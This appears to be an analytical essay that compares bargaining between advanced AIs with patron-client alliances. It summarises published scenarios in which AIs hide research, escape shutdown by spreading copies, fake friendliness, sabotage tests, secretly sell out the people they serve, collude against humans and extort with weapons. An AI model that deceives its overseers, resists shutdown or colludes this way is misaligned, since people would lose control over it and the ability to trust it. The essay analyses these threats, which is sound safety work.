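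Culp also points out that a weaker AI can still do great harm to a stronger one. The Chinese AI might get China to threaten or bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. A weak friendly AI might have similar power over its rivals. These examples depend on humans still commanding armies and owning the buildings where AIs run. As long as they do, humans have some bargaining power of their own, but Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a later time, when people could no longer resist much.

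People who expect AIs to cooperate have answers to Culp. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that making AIs visibly trustworthy could take a lot of work, but think the benefits would justify it, since many more deals become possible once neither side can cheat. Two AIs that built their successor together, checking each step, would not have to trust each other much. Such checking helps most when the AIs are about equally capable, and less in Culp's example, where the weaker AI might miss a trick that the stronger one had hidden in the design.

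Ruthenis's main argument does not depend on AIs merging their values. He notes that humans sometimes keep international treaties without reading each other's minds, and he expects AIs to do at least as well. The governments at Ghent could not prove their good faith, but they still agreed to stop fighting and leave their remaining disputes to commissioners. AIs might reach a similarly crude agreement at people's expense long before they could merge their values.

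Today's AI systems cannot merge in Dai's sense, and their ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually. Culp's doubts therefore apply most strongly to the first AIs that could challenge human control and less strongly to their successors.

People can also make collusion harder. Another of Ruthenis's readers pointed out that companies can run an AI as a service that handles each request with no memory of earlier ones. Such a system would have no information about who was asking or whether anyone was watching, and no past dealings with other AIs to build on. This safeguard would help, but companies already give many AI agents memory and let them exchange messages, because that makes them more useful.

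The obstacles Culp describes could also prevent agreements between AIs and humans, and may be more severe there. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to this case. War destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

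Goldstein expects both problems between humans and AIs, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and an AI whose power is growing cannot easily promise to respect today's bargain once it is strong enough to demand a better one. The two sides may also lack focal points, which are obvious limits that each expects the other to respect. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, for example, but an AI may have no cities for humans to spare.

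He limits this analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power, because a bargaining theory does not apply when one side is vastly more powerful than the other. His reasons also apply to deals between such AIs. Two AIs may improve at different speeds, and the one falling behind would have to worry about what its partner will demand later. But they would probably have more in common with each other than either has with humans, including similar ways of analysing information. Ruthenis's argument requires only that AIs find bargaining easier among themselves than with humans, which may be true even if bargaining is difficult for everyone.

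Failed negotiations between AIs could also endanger people by leading to war. Poland, whose patrons went to war, had lost far more of its people by 1945 than Czechoslovakia, whose patrons had made a deal.

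## The view that a friendly AI would bargain for the people it serves

Britain promised to defend Poland mainly for its own safety. People who expect a friendly AI to be more reliable than a great power think it would have a different motive. Its people's welfare would be among its aims, so if it abandoned them in a deal, it would lose what it was bargaining for.

In the earlier inequality, a settlement becomes more attractive as the rival's offer, G, grows. A government can use the offer to benefit its own citizens while the client bears the loss. An AI that cared only about the people it serves would use it only for them. It would still make deals with rivals, but only deals that left its people better off than they would be with no deal. For example, it would accept land or computing power in return for a concession only if it could use these to do its people more good than the concession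 did them harm.

The argument weakens if the AI also cares about other things. An AI that wanted both to protect people and to do research for the sake of research would value laboratories that did nothing for people, and a rival could offer it such laboratories. The view therefore depends on the AI ranking people's welfare far above its other aims.

### An alliance of partly friendly AIs

A friendly AI might not have to bargain alone. In the discussion of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the reader who compared AIs to the wartime democracies accused Ruthenis of attacking a weak argument. The reader expected developers to partly succeed in aligning several AIs. These AIs would share some of what people want, whereas AIs that seek power for unrelated ends have no more in common with one another than with people. The power-seeking AIs might then ally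 out of necessity, but they would turn on each other if they won. Ruthenis conceded that he had not answered the strongest argument of this kind, though he insisted that many people hold the position he attacked.

A little algebra shows how partly friendly AIs could do better together than apart. Suppose one AI values each outcome at h + e, where h is what the outcome is worth to people and e is the AI's own distortion. Another has the opposite distortion and values the outcome at h − e. If they merged in the way Dai described, with weight w on the first, their successor would value it at

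U = w(h + e) + (1 − w)(h − e) = h + (2w − 1)e

If the two AIs have equal weight, their distortions cancel and the successor's goals match what people want exactly. If the first AI's weight, w, is 0.8, 60 percent of its distortion remains.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a related result for AIs that compete for a user. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which wants good treatment for patients but also favours one company's drugs. No single AI is a trustworthy adviser, but if every company has one in the market, the biases cancel and the AIs' aims average out to the doctor's own. The general result requires that some weighted combination of the AIs' aims, with no negative weights, come close to what the user wants. A user who tests all the AIs and picks the one that serves her best can then do about as well as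 she would with a perfectly aligned one, because the AIs must compete to be chosen.

The paper also tests how easily real models meet this condition. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under one set of instructions, to stand in for a human, and under up to 100 rewordings of them, to stand in for imperfect AIs. The best combination of these AIs matched the "human" substantially better than any single one did. The results were much the same for film ratings and for people's answers to opinion polls.

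The theorem is less reassuring for people whose patron is negotiating with its rivals. The user in the model makes the final decision, so the AIs can achieve their goals only by influencing her. AIs that could settle matters among themselves would not need to win her over. The theorem also requires the AIs to have different faults. If developers all train their models in similar ways, the models may share a fault, and no weighting will remove it.

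The wartime comparison is also less reassuring than Ruthenis's reader intended. In return for Soviet help, the democracies made concessions, some of which harmed Poland. Friendly AIs that needed an unfriendly AI's help to win might have to make similar concessions.

### Safer-4 and the sale of China

Two published scenarios describe in detail how a friendly AI might bargain with a rival. They are more useful as thought experiments than as forecasts, because the structure of the bargains does not depend on the dates or the technology.

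Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the first, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In one of the story's two endings, called the slowdown, the American company OpenBrain discovers that its best AI, Agent-4, has been hiding research so that it can shape its successor to its own ends. The company shuts it down and builds a series of safer models, starting with one that reasons in readable English. By 2028 it has Safer-4, which is friendly and far more capable than any human. The Chinese company DeepCent suspects its own AI has the same fault as Agent-4 but cannot slow down without falling further behind. It tries a quick fix that fails, and ends up with DeepCent-2, which only pretends to be friendly.

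When the two countries hold a summit in June 2028, both delegations take advice from their AIs, which in effect run the talks. The next month DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits, in deniable terms, that it cares nothing for China and would trade away its people for very little. It wants power, computing resources and research problems to work on forever. Safer-4 replies that it wants to fill the universe with settlements of Americans and their allies. They divide space according to their strength, so Safer-4 gets most of it. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and leaves it to Safer-4. It will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of space.

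Since neither AI trusts the other, they design a third, Consensus-1. Its first duty is to enforce their treaty, and no later order or retraining can override this. They also design chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They need not replace every chip, because once a large majority run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war.

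This arrangement avoids one difficulty Culp raised about the other ending, in which the AIs build a successor that combines their values. Consensus-1 has to understand the terms of a treaty, which is probably easier than inheriting two sets of values. Its makers still have to check that it will enforce those terms, and people could hardly check this themselves.

The AIs also write what the story calls a decoy, a peace treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. The machinery that enforces it will also enforce the secret deal. DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the decoy, while Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole discussion. The public in both countries welcomes the peace. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides had been planning for years, and elections follow. The Communist Party realises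 only then that DeepCent-2 must have betrayed it.

### Elara-3 and the quarter share

Kokotajlo has since admitted that this ending is flawed because Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down without a fight. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from his group, the AI Futures Project, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. The writer, who signs as Steven, produced it as part of a research programme for newcomers to AI safety. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland helped him choose the events.

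In this version three American companies are almost level, and one of them, Elaris Labs, has a friendly AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. After the shutdown it spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil. Iranian drones then strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response.

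Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly. They have acquired conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them, but they say a settlement would be better for everyone. Under the settlement, Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also keeps Earth, which the other two hardly want. Elara-3 reports the entire discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 mention only an arms-control treaty to the governments they work with.

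Consensus-1 will enforce this deal too, but making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Foreign inspectors watch the data centres that stay open. In the decades that follow, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late that their AIs had betrayed them.

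| | Safer-4's deal | Elara-3's deal |
|---|---|---|
| At the table | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| Told the whole truth | The White House | The highest levels of the US government |
| Told only about the public treaty | China's leaders and the public everywhere | China, Agent-4's other hosts and the public everywhere |
| What enforced it | Consensus-1 on new chips | Shutdowns and inspections, then Consensus-1 |
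| Who lost | China's rulers | China's rulers, other authoritarian regimes, and humanity, which lost three-quarters of space |

Steven borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier story, so the similarity of the two endings does not make either more likely. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. Kokotajlo found the rush from crisis to grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. But he took the story seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out such crises.

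Both stories also assume that the American AI is friendly, so they can show what could still go wrong if people had a friendly AI, but not that one is likely.

### Telling a friendly AI from one that pretends

The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* are wrong to trust DeepCent-2, but they have reasons to. It has worked well for them and has produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. American diplomats say they can prove otherwise if they are allowed to examine its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to tests that Safer-4 has designed, and they have older Chinese models build and run them. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at the data centres, and the discussion gets no further.

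The Americans' position is not much better, although in the story they turn out to be right to trust Safer-4. AIs wrote most of its tests and safety arguments, and OpenBrain's researchers know that if they have made a mistake, they will not find out in time. Safer-4's candid report to the White House does not settle the question either, because an AI that had made a second, worse deal could have delivered the same report, and confessing to one secret would have made it seem less likely to have another.

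A test is informative only if pretenders tend to fail it. Suppose people think an AI has a 50 percent chance of being friendly, that a friendly AI passes a test 95 percent of the time, and that a pretender passes it 80 percent of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the AI is friendly to only about 54 percent. If pretenders passed just 20 percent of the time, a pass would raise it to about 83 percent.

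Some tests might be that good. OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 by taking frozen copies of it from different weeks, isolating them and asking each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when the researchers press them for details. Honest copies would not have needed to coordinate, because each could have described what happened. Steven counts this as a general advantage of friendly AIs, since false stories have inconsistencies that true ones don't.

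His own scenario shows how a capable liar can reduce that advantage. The American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for a week. Elara-3 grows more certain that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its own records and points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts down Agent-4 anyway and lets Elara-3 continue under tight control. Other governments hear Agent-4's claim that the Americans shut it down because it refused to be a tool for their dominance. They already fear the United States, so the lie sounds plausible, and an alliance with Agent-4 seems safer than depending on Elara-3.

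### Friendly to whom

An AI can be entirely faithful to the people it serves and still endanger everyone else. DeepCent-2 betrays China in a deal with Safer-4, the friendly AI. From Beijing, the deal would look like the Munich Agreement, with Safer-4 in Germany's place. Safer-4's rule is far milder than Germany's was. No blood is shed, elections follow, and poverty disappears even in developing countries. But the Chinese did not choose any of this, and they would have been just as powerless if Safer-4 had wanted something worse for them.

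America's allies do somewhat better in the AI Futures Project scenario. The United States gives the closest of them, including Japan, Germany and France, votes on the committee that oversees its AI. These votes are limited to a few very important matters, such as anything that could give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict. Yet only the highest levels of the American government know about the agreement to divide space, so these allies apparently have no say in the most important decision.

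Even Americans might wonder which of them the AI serves. In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls Safer-4. They discuss whether it should give everyone's interests equal weight, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they mostly avoid deciding. The story leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or uses the AI to keep it permanently. If the committee kept its power, Safer-4 could be perfectly loyal to it without helping the other 340 million or so Americans.

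The same problem could arise with an AI that served all of humanity, if a rival demanded that it give up some people in exchange for leaving the rest alone. People might agree in advance to let the AI accept such terms if nobody knew who would be given up and everyone's chance of survival improved. But once the rival had named a country, the people living there would have no reason to regard the AI as their representative. To stay loyal to everyone, a patron would have to look for terms that spread the loss among them.

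### Threats against a patron that cares

Caring about people can also make an AI easier to coerce. In the earlier example, the patron stood firm once V, the client's worth to it, rose from 10 to 16, and a friendly AI might well value its people that highly. But it would also count their deaths in a war as a loss to itself, which a more selfish patron would not. If this raises C from 8 to 14, standing firm is worth 0.5 × 16 − 14 = −6, while the deal is still worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the AI takes the deal.

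Any C above 9 would have this effect. The AI's concern for people adds 6 to both V and C. But it has only an even chance of saving what it values, so the higher V adds 3 to the value of fighting, while the higher C takes away 6. For the AI to stand firm again, R, the loss from breaking its promise, would have to exceed 8, or the chance of a successful defence would have to exceed about 81 percent. These numbers are invented, and a friendly AI would also have to count whatever its people suffered under the deal, but the example shows that a patron that cares more will not necessarily fight harder.

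In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 think they have only about a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, yet they get three-quarters of space. They can ask for more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring and prefers a small, safe share to the risk of losing everything, and they exploit this.

This outcome conflicts with a premise for arguments about AI safety that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). It holds that whatever strategy an unfriendly AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans of similar size can use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. If this were true of Elara-3's side, which is the stronger one, that side should have ended up with more than half of space. But Elara-3 cannot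 copy its rivals' strategy of threatening people with disease, because the rivals do not care whether people die.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* analyses when threats of this kind succeed. In its main example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. The threat is strong because carrying it out would hurt Bob 20 times as much as Alice, and because she could gain twice as much as she risks. But if Bob pays, he may eventually lose far more than $1,000, since other people will learn that threatening him works.

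The payoffs resemble those of an ordinary trade, in which two parties also bargain to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. But trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never bargained, while an extortionist demands concessions for not doing harm that it would otherwise have had little reason to do. Agent-4's offer mixes the two. It is partly a normal peace offer, because Agent-4 wants power and has its own reason to fight. But Agent-4 also gets a larger share than its strength would earn, because a war would be so terrible for people, and that extra part comes from extortion.

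One defence is a counterthreat. If Bob had a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, and she were sure he would press it in revenge, she would be risking $2,500 to gain $1,000. A friendly AI could similarly threaten the computers and territory its rivals want. This would deter Agent-4 and Deep-2 less, because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing and think controlling galaxies is worth the risk of destruction.

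Partly friendly AIs could also form an alliance and agree to punish anyone who threatened people, since such a threat would harm every AI that cared about those people. This may be the best reason for such AIs to join forces. If they failed to coordinate, though, the extortionist could threaten them one at a time.

A friendly AI might also refuse to give in to any threat. If its rivals could inspect its reasoning and see that it would always refuse, they would have no reason to threaten it. But if it could also inspect theirs, it might see that they had committed to carrying out the threat if it refused, and then giving in would look sensible. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it is unclear whether such transparency helps the extortionist or the victim. If refusing turned out to be a mistake, people could die because of a policy that the AI had adopted on their behalf. Some researchers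 therefore want to redirect threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests ways of giving an AI an additional goal that its principal doesn't care about, so that extortionists threaten that goal instead.

### Loyal compromise or sale

A lawyer who settles a case for less than the client hoped to win may still have served the client well, if the settlement was better than the likely result of a trial. But a lawyer who settled to save time, or in return for a favour from the other side, has betrayed the client. The amount alone does not show which happened, and the same is true of Elara-3's 25 percent.

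A deal should be judged by whether the people it affects would have accepted it if they had known what the AI knew. Suppose the deal offers them a quarter of space, and without it they have some chance of keeping all of space but will otherwise lose everything. If twice as much space is twice as good for them, they should accept only if their chance of keeping it all is below 25 percent. If extra space matters less the more of it they have, a quarter of space is worth more than 25 percent of the whole to them. For example, if its value grows with the square root of their share, a quarter is worth half as much as the whole, and they should accept if their chance is below 50 percent.

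Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they would probably fail to take over, which gives people about a 90 percent chance of winning. Under either rule, Elara-3 should have refused the deal. Accepting makes sense only if a quarter of space would give people at least nine-tenths of what they could want from the whole, or if even a victorious war would be horrifying. Both may well be true, since few people have plans for distant galaxies and the rivals have biological weapons. If so, Elara-3 protected what its people valued most by giving up something they hardly wanted. But if it accepted only because it was more cautious than they were, it gave away their share to satisfy its own preferences, even if its motives were kind.

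Elara-3 left the decision to its principals, whereas DeepCent-2 hid the deal and kept the proceeds. But consent is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, as Czechoslovakia's consent in September 1938 showed. Although the White House was freer to refuse than Czechoslovakia, it relied on Elara-3 to report how dangerous the rivals were and what they would accept. An AI that wanted a settlement could get consent by exaggerating the danger, so honest reporting matters more than the formal right to decide.

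An AI that leaves every decision to people may also do badly for them. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that goes along with its users' mistakes will lose ground to rivals that don't make them, especially if people cannot follow the more complicated strategies. Christiano replied that people need not give narrow orders, such as to start a car company, and could instead tell the AI to gain influence for them to use later as they wish. That instruction would let the AI compete, but the AI would have to judge which concessions they would mind. Safer-4 uses this freedom when it bargains for settlements across the universe, while noting that the people it serves are not yet ambitious enough to want them.

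People could judge a proposed settlement better if they had more time. Kokotajlo's group does not recommend the deals in its scenarios. In July 2026 it called for the major powers to make an agreement themselves, with the United States and China accepting a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The slowdown would spread development that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade.

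Time matters more because such a settlement could be permanent. Clients and patrons have often revised their treaties when circumstances changed, but Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 build Consensus-1 to ignore any later order to change its main task. This makes their promises credible, but also means that people could never correct a bad bargain. A loyal AI might have to accept such terms to avoid a war, but it would be binding people not yet born, who might have more use for the rest of space than the officials who approved the deal.

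## How often allies keep their promises, and what makes them do so

Client states have had to rely on their patrons' word, because no state has ever had anything like Consensus-1 to enforce its treaties. Since 1980, political scientists have tried to measure how often allies keep their promises. Their overall estimates range from about a quarter of the time to three-quarters. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as a promise and as keeping one.

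### Counting kept promises

Researchers usually start with a list of wars, identify the allies of the countries that fought, and check what those allies did. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews this work for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The first two studies, both from 1980, measured only whether allies joined the war, and found that they did in 27 and 23 percent of cases.

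These figures were puzzling, because leaders would hardly bother to negotiate alliances that failed three times out of four. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) explained that many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and many did not require anyone to fight. A state that had promised only to stay neutral kept its word by staying out of the war. They therefore compared each ally's conduct with what its treaty required, and counted a promise as broken if the ally fought against its partner or failed to send help it had promised. By this standard, allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1945.

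In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds then asked which states break their promises. She reasoned that alliances are burdensome to form, so leaders mostly form those they expect to honour. She therefore expected violations when something had changed since the signing, or when a state had little to lose by breaking its word. Her data for 1816 to 1944 fit both ideas. States were more likely to break promises after their power or their way of making policy had changed, and major powers and non-democracies broke them more often than others. The finding about major powers is worrying for clients, who usually need one as their patron.

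Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in a 2018 article, and allies looked much less reliable. According to Storm, they found that allies kept 50 percent of all their promises but only 41 percent of promises to defend a partner, which matter most to a client. For defence pacts tested since 1945, the figure was 14 percent. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards, which implies that allies kept about 61 percent in the earlier period.

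The newest estimate is more encouraging. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data and several coding rules to estimate that, over two centuries, allies met their obligations in about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered. They find that reliability was lower after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

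| Estimate | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 1980 | Up to 1965 | Alliances of all kinds | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whatever each treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All kinds | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence pacts | About 61% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |
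| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | Two centuries | Alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

### What the low figure since 1945 contains

Many of the cases Storm lists behind the 14 percent have little to do with a patron deserting a client, so the figure doesn't measure a client's chance of rescue. The Arab League accounts for seven of the violations. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 produced three, because Hungary had overlapping treaties with the Soviet Union, Romania and the Warsaw Pact as a whole. Another three come from a short fight between France and Tunisia over a naval base in 1961, in which the clients, France's former colonies in Africa, did not join their patron.

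The United States appears to have the worst record of all. Storm excludes the cases in which the United States owed nobody help, which leaves five tests of its promises. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count all five as violations. Two of them come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised in two different treaties to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without attacking the other.

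The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 is also among the five. The United States gave Taiwan howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply ships through international waters and assembled a fleet with five aircraft carriers. China agreed to a ceasefire in October and later resumed only limited shelling. But the dataset counts an ally as taking part in a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops. The Americans never fired on Chinese forces, so their promise counts as broken.

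Storm argues reasonably that help short of war should count when it achieves what the alliance was for, but it is hard to decide what help is enough. If arms and money were enough, Britain's late export credits to Poland in 1939 might count as keeping its promise even if it had never declared war. The strict rule, which requires an ally to go to war, is also too generous in some cases. Britain and France would pass because they went to war in 1939, although they did almost nothing to help Poland while it was fighting.

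The wording of American treaties also makes it harder to count broken promises. Nearly all of the country's two-party defence treaties require each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". President Eisenhower, whose government made more than a third of the country's postwar defence alliances, took care to avoid commitments that would limit its freedom to act. A researcher who treats such a clause as a promise to fight will find more violations than one who reads it literally, and a client state may also mistake the clause for such a promise.

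### The promises that nobody tested

A deeper problem with all these studies is that they count a promise only if there is a war. Between 1945 and 2003, wars tested 19 percent of the defence alliances in force, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period. NATO is missing altogether. Its members have invoked Article 5 once, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but the datasets cover only wars between states.

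The alliances missing from the count are unlikely to resemble the others, because a rival chooses whom to attack and tends to leave a client alone if it believes the patron will fight. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds found that promises to defend a country reduced the chance that anyone would start a military dispute with it. The count therefore omits the alliances that work best, leaving those that a rival already doubted.

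Other missing cases make allies look more reliable than they are. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford 2022) shows that signs of unreliability attract challenges but also lead members of the alliance to make concessions rather than risk a war. These disputes end without testing the alliance. Czechoslovakia, for example, gave up its borderlands in 1938 without a war. A count based on wars omits this case, although a list of broken alliances in *How International Reputation Matters* records French violations in both 1938 and 1939.

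An example with invented numbers shows how large the two distortions could be. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them the patron is firm and would keep its promise 95 percent of the time, and in the other 20 the patron is weak and would keep it 30 percent of the time. Overall, patrons would keep 82 percent of their promises. But if rivals attack 5 percent of the clients with firm patrons and half of those with weak ones, there will be 4 wars involving firm patrons and 10 involving weak ones. On average, patrons would keep 6.8 of those 14 promises, so a researcher studying those wars would report a rate of 49 percent.

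If 5 of the 10 clients with weak patrons give in before any fighting starts, only 9 wars remain. The reported rate then rises to 59 percent, even though those 5 clients have lost whatever their rivals demanded.

Which figure a client should apply to itself therefore depends on whether a rival is threatening it. In quiet times, the 82 percent is the better guide. Once a rival has begun to make threats, the client's patron is much more likely to be weak, because the rival has probably noticed signs of weakness. The real figures are unknown, and no dataset of wars can supply them. The record does show that allies have often fought for one another when they could have stayed out, but also that they have often broken promises to fight.

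### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon divided the ways a patron can make its promise more believable into two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to lose something later if they break their word, as Chamberlain did by making his promise to Poland in front of Parliament. They sink costs when they spend something now that they cannot get back, such as the money to build a base.

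In the earlier inequality, a patron stands firm if pV − C > G − R. Tying hands raises R, what the patron loses by breaking its promise, so it gives the patron more reason to stand firm in a crisis. Sinking costs changes nothing in the inequality, because the money is gone whether the patron fights or makes a deal. It can only reveal something about V, the client's worth to the patron, since a rival may infer that the patron would not spend so much on a client it did not value.

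Such proof can be expensive. In the earlier example, a patron fights if V is 16 and sells its client if V is 10. Suppose the rival cannot tell which patron it faces, and will attack unless the patron spends enough to convince it that V is 16. If the rival stays away, the patron keeps its client without a war. A patron that values its client at 16 would otherwise fight and end with 0, so it gains by spending anything up to 16. A patron that values its client at 10 would otherwise sell it and end with −1, so it would spend up to 11 to pass for the committed patron. The committed patron must therefore spend more than 11 to prove itself.

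A patron loses nothing by making a pledge if the rival then stays away, but if the rival attacks anyway, the patron may have to fight a war it would rather have avoided. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands (making it harder to back down later) than by sinking costs (spending money up front), although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

A promise binds a leader only if someone can punish the leader for breaking it. In a democracy, voters can. Rubin cites an experiment by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks in which majorities of the public felt a strong moral obligation to defend their country's allies and would have supported doing so. Autocrats have less to fear from voters, so they must rely on personal ties or a record of standing firm to make their promises credible.

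The evidence is mixed on whether clients should look for a democratic patron. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that reliability depends on a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to renege, not on its domestic institutions. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that democratic leaders foresee the consequences of breaking a promise and so may prefer limited or flexible ones. A client that chooses a democratic patron may therefore get a promise that is easy to keep because it requires little of the patron.

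Publicity cannot fully explain why allies keep their promises either. Raymond Kuo notes in *Following the Leader* that nearly all alliances before the First World War were secret. Voters could not have punished leaders for breaking promises they had never heard of, yet allies kept more of their promises before 1945 than afterwards. The comparison is rough because the earlier period includes the public treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, but it suggests that many governments had other reasons to keep their word.

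### Soldiers as a pledge

A patron can also station troops with its client. During the Cold War the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, that was too small to hold out against the forces around it. The economist Thomas Schelling thought it still protected the city, because an attack would have killed American soldiers and their deaths would have drawn the United States into a war. This gave the Soviet Union reason not to attack (War on the Rocks summarises his argument this way). A force like this, called a tripwire, makes it harder for the patron to abandon its client once fighting has begun.

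Dan Reiter and Paul Poast reject this reasoning in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They argue that a small force cannot stop an attacker from taking what it wants and digging in, after which the patron would have to drive the attacker out. The soldiers' deaths may also fail to provoke the patron into a larger war. In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, they call the idea "peace through body bags". They think troops deter only if there are enough of them to change the local balance of power.

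Reiter and Poast believe that American forces in South Korea did deter the North in 1949. The last American combat troops left that June, only a few hundred advisers remained, and North Korea invaded a year later. The timing supports their view, but by then the communists had also won the civil war in China, and Stalin had dropped his earlier objections to an invasion. The United States came back and fought for three years, which shows that a protector may still defend an ally after failing to deter an attack.

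Slack's doctoral dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), argues instead that researchers have underestimated small forces. In this theory, nationalism makes people angry at an attack on their country's soldiers wherever it happens, so even a small deployment commits the government to fight. Slack's cases include French troops in Chad, Cyprus in 1974 and the American presence around Taiwan in 1954.

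Cyprus does not fit the theory well. Greece had about 950 soldiers on the island under the treaties that made Cyprus independent. Turkey invaded anyway, and some of those soldiers died. Greece mobilised its army but did not go to war. It was much weaker than Turkey in the area and its military government was collapsing, so nationalism alone was not enough to make it fight.

The inequality helps explain why both sides in this dispute can find supporting examples. Suppose a tripwire raises R from 3 to 6. With the earlier values, the patron will now fight. But if the attacker wins quickly and digs in, the patron's chance of success, p, might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Fighting is then worth 3 − 8 = −5 and a deal is worth 2 − 6 = −4, so the patron makes the deal even though its soldiers have died. It would fight only if R exceeded 7. A small force can therefore hold a patron to its promise only where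 the attacker cannot win quickly or where the patron's public is very angry.

West Berlin is not conclusive evidence, because the Soviet Union may have held back for other reasons, above all the danger of nuclear war. On balance, Reiter and Poast give clients the safer advice. A token force relies only on the anger of a distant public. A large force raises p as well as R, and its upkeep is a sunk cost that shows how much the patron values the client. The United States had as many as 193,000 soldiers in Europe after 1945 and still kept about 60,000 there at the end of the century.

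### What other allies conclude

A patron usually has more than one client, and many leaders have believed that deserting one would frighten the rest. President Lyndon Johnson said that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, "no nation can ever again have the same confidence in American promise". Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing compared loyalty to money in a bank, which a state earns by supporting its allies and can draw on later. If they were right, each client is somewhat safer when its patron has others, because abandoning one would damage the patron's standing with all of them.

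The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubted that a state could earn a reputation for standing by its allies. He argued that people attribute behaviour to character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they like it. Allies who see a patron defend someone will assume that it had no choice or that its own interests were at stake. If it deserts someone, they may blame its character, but they will not always expect it to do the same again. He concluded that a patron would be foolish to fight for the sake of its reputation.

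In *What Allies Want*, Iain Henry (2020) argues that allies look for signs that their patron's interests match their own. He thinks both views wrongly assume that allies always want to see loyalty. If two clients come under attack at once and the patron can save only one, each will want the patron to desert the other. A client that fears being drawn into a war may be relieved when its patron refuses to back a reckless ally.

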